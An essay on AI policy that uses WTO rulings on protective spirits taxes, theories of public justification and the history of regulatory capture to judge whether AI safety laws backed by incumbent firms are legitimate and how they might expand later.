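In trade law, judges can identify a protective rule without proving what anyone intended. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not tax imports in a way that protects competing domestic products. In 1996 the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against Japan for taxing shochu, a Japanese spirit, less than imported spirits such as whisky. It held that protection was "not an issue of intent" and that judges could usually detect it from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure".

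A 1999 case about Chile shows how this works. Chile taxed spirits according to their strength, which sounds neutral, but the rates matched the difference between local and foreign drinks remarkably well:

| Alcohol content | Tax rate | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| 35% or less | 27% | About 75% of Chilean production |
| Above 35%, up to 39% | Rises by 4 percentage points for each degree | Very few spirits of any kind |
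| Above 39% | 47% | About 95% of competing imports |

About half of Chile's spirits production had exactly 35% alcohol, the highest strength that still qualified for the lowest tax rate. Chile pointed out that most of the spirits sold in the top bracket were also Chilean. The WTO Appellate Body replied that imports might be scarce partly because Chile had protected its producers in the past. Chile listed four aims for the tax, including discouraging drinking, but did not explain why the rate rose so steeply over four percentage points of alcohol and then stopped rising, so the Appellate Body concluded that the tax protected domestic producers.

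They asked only whether the tax's structure fitted Chile's aims, not whether the tax was necessary to achieve them. They also refused to assume that Chile was still discriminating just because it had done so before, since that would come close to presuming bad faith.

An AI bill can use a neutral criterion in the same way. For example, a bill might allow a developer to release a powerful model only if the developer has run a safety programme for at least three years. The bill names no company, but the leading companies would qualify at once and no new company could. The drafter should explain why the minimum is three years. If newer programmes miss many more dangers, the requirement has a safety reason. If nobody can explain the number, we can infer that the requirement serves to protect the leading companies from competition, even without knowing the drafter's motives. California's SB 53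 does well on this test because its heaviest duties fall on the developers with the highest revenue.

If a rule has a protective design, the clause that makes it protective needs a better explanation, and legislators could often change that clause without losing the safety benefit. The design does not prove that the rule does more harm than good.

### Whether people may support one law for different reasons

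Even an effective law might be illegitimate if people have the wrong kind of reasons for supporting it. Some philosophers believe a government may force people to obey a law only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes their dispute over which reasons count. *Consensus* theorists want reasons that everyone can share, or at least assess by common standards. *Convergence* theorists let each person have a different reason, as when one person trades apples for another's bananas and both are better off.

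The consensus view is more common, but *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends the convergence view and suggests that it may appeal to religious critics of liberal theory. An evangelical might support an AI safety law because of her faith, and a secular researcher because he fears that people will lose control of AI. A convergence theorist can count both reasons, while a consensus theorist would set the religious one aside and ask whether a shared interest, such as not dying in a catastrophe, is enough to justify the law.

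Profit is a more doubtful reason. "This law will hurt our competitors" is plainly not a reason everyone can share. Convergence theorists can recognise it as a reason *for the company*, but according to the encyclopedia, reasons that concern only one's own benefit may be unable to justify a law. Self-interested reasons fit more easily into bargaining theories. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rules are justified when self-interested people would rationally agree to them. On his view, a company's profit counts, but so do its rivals' losses.

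For a mixed coalition, the answer matters less than one might expect. Even if profit gives an incumbent a good reason to accept a law, the incumbent's profit gives no reason to the founder of a start-up that the law burdens. She needs a reason of her own, such as avoiding harm from someone else's model, that is strong enough to justify the burden on her. Most theorists also ask what people would accept if they were better informed, so her mistaken belief that the law would bankrupt her would not make it illegitimate. Because these theories concern the reasons people have, whether or not they state them, a law can be legitimate even if the lobbyist who promoted it cared only about sales.

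The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied a more practical kind of agreement, which he called an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people settle on a particular result without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, proposing that researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with its long-term risks could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks.

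In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) made a similar proposal and listed policies that both groups could support "each for their own reasons". These included more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure what models can do, a public system for tracking incidents, and clear liability for harm. They also suggested a government body to oversee AI auditors, like the one for auditors of American public companies.

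Both of these groups are Baptists in Yandle's sense, so their agreement is more likely to last than one between a Baptist and a bootlegger. A researcher worried about biased hiring software and one worried about biological weapons would look for different things in an audit, but both want the auditor to find problems. A developer that supports the same audit law may prefer an auditor who finds nothing. It agrees with the advocates about the law's wording but not its purpose, which will matter when someone has to interpret the law.

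### Whether sincerity matters if the rule works

DuPont's reasons for supporting the ozone treaty made no difference to the ozone layer. If a rule works, its supporters' sincerity is irrelevant, as long as the rule's text stays the same and people can measure its effects. This argument is less convincing for AI safety laws, because their effects are hard to measure and officials will keep revising their details.

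After a law passes, officials write standards and decide which violations to pursue, and legislators amend the text. The law's supporters will try to influence each of these decisions, and their motives help predict what they will ask for.

When Tennessee began licensing funeral directors in 1951, for example, the law covered services such as embalming, cremation and burial, for which some training seems reasonable. In 1972 the legislature extended it to anyone who sold funeral merchandise, including caskets. Someone in 1951 could have foreseen this by asking what funeral directors might want next, and not only whether embalmers should be trained. An AI licensing law might grow in the same way, starting with the developers of the most powerful models and later reaching small companies that adapt those models for hospitals or schools.

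An estimate of a rule's value can include this risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year as written, but would do $50 million a year of net harm if legislators later extended it to small companies. If the chance of that is 20%, the law is worth $70 million a year on average. If the supporters' motives and influence raise the chance to 70%, the law does $5 million a year of net harm on average. This law is worse than no law only if the chance exceeds two-thirds, so a modest suspicion about motives would not be enough to reject it.

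Supporters' motives are a better guide to what they will attempt than to what they will achieve. The distillers who backed the American food law of 1906 could not control how the government applied it. Safety advocates may also withdraw their support from a company over a bill's details, as many did when they read Anthropic's draft.

A company's interests are probably a better guide to its future conduct than its leaders' sincerity. A sincere founder can retire or lose control to investors, but the company will still profit from weaker rivals. Someone predicting how Anthropic would treat a testing law in ten years will learn more from what it could gain by an amendment than from whether Amodei means what he says today. Even a sincere advocate who has campaigned for a particular test for years may keep defending it after better tests exist.

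If the main worry is how supporters will change a law later, legislators can often limit those changes instead of rejecting the law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, bars officials from lowering its thresholds.
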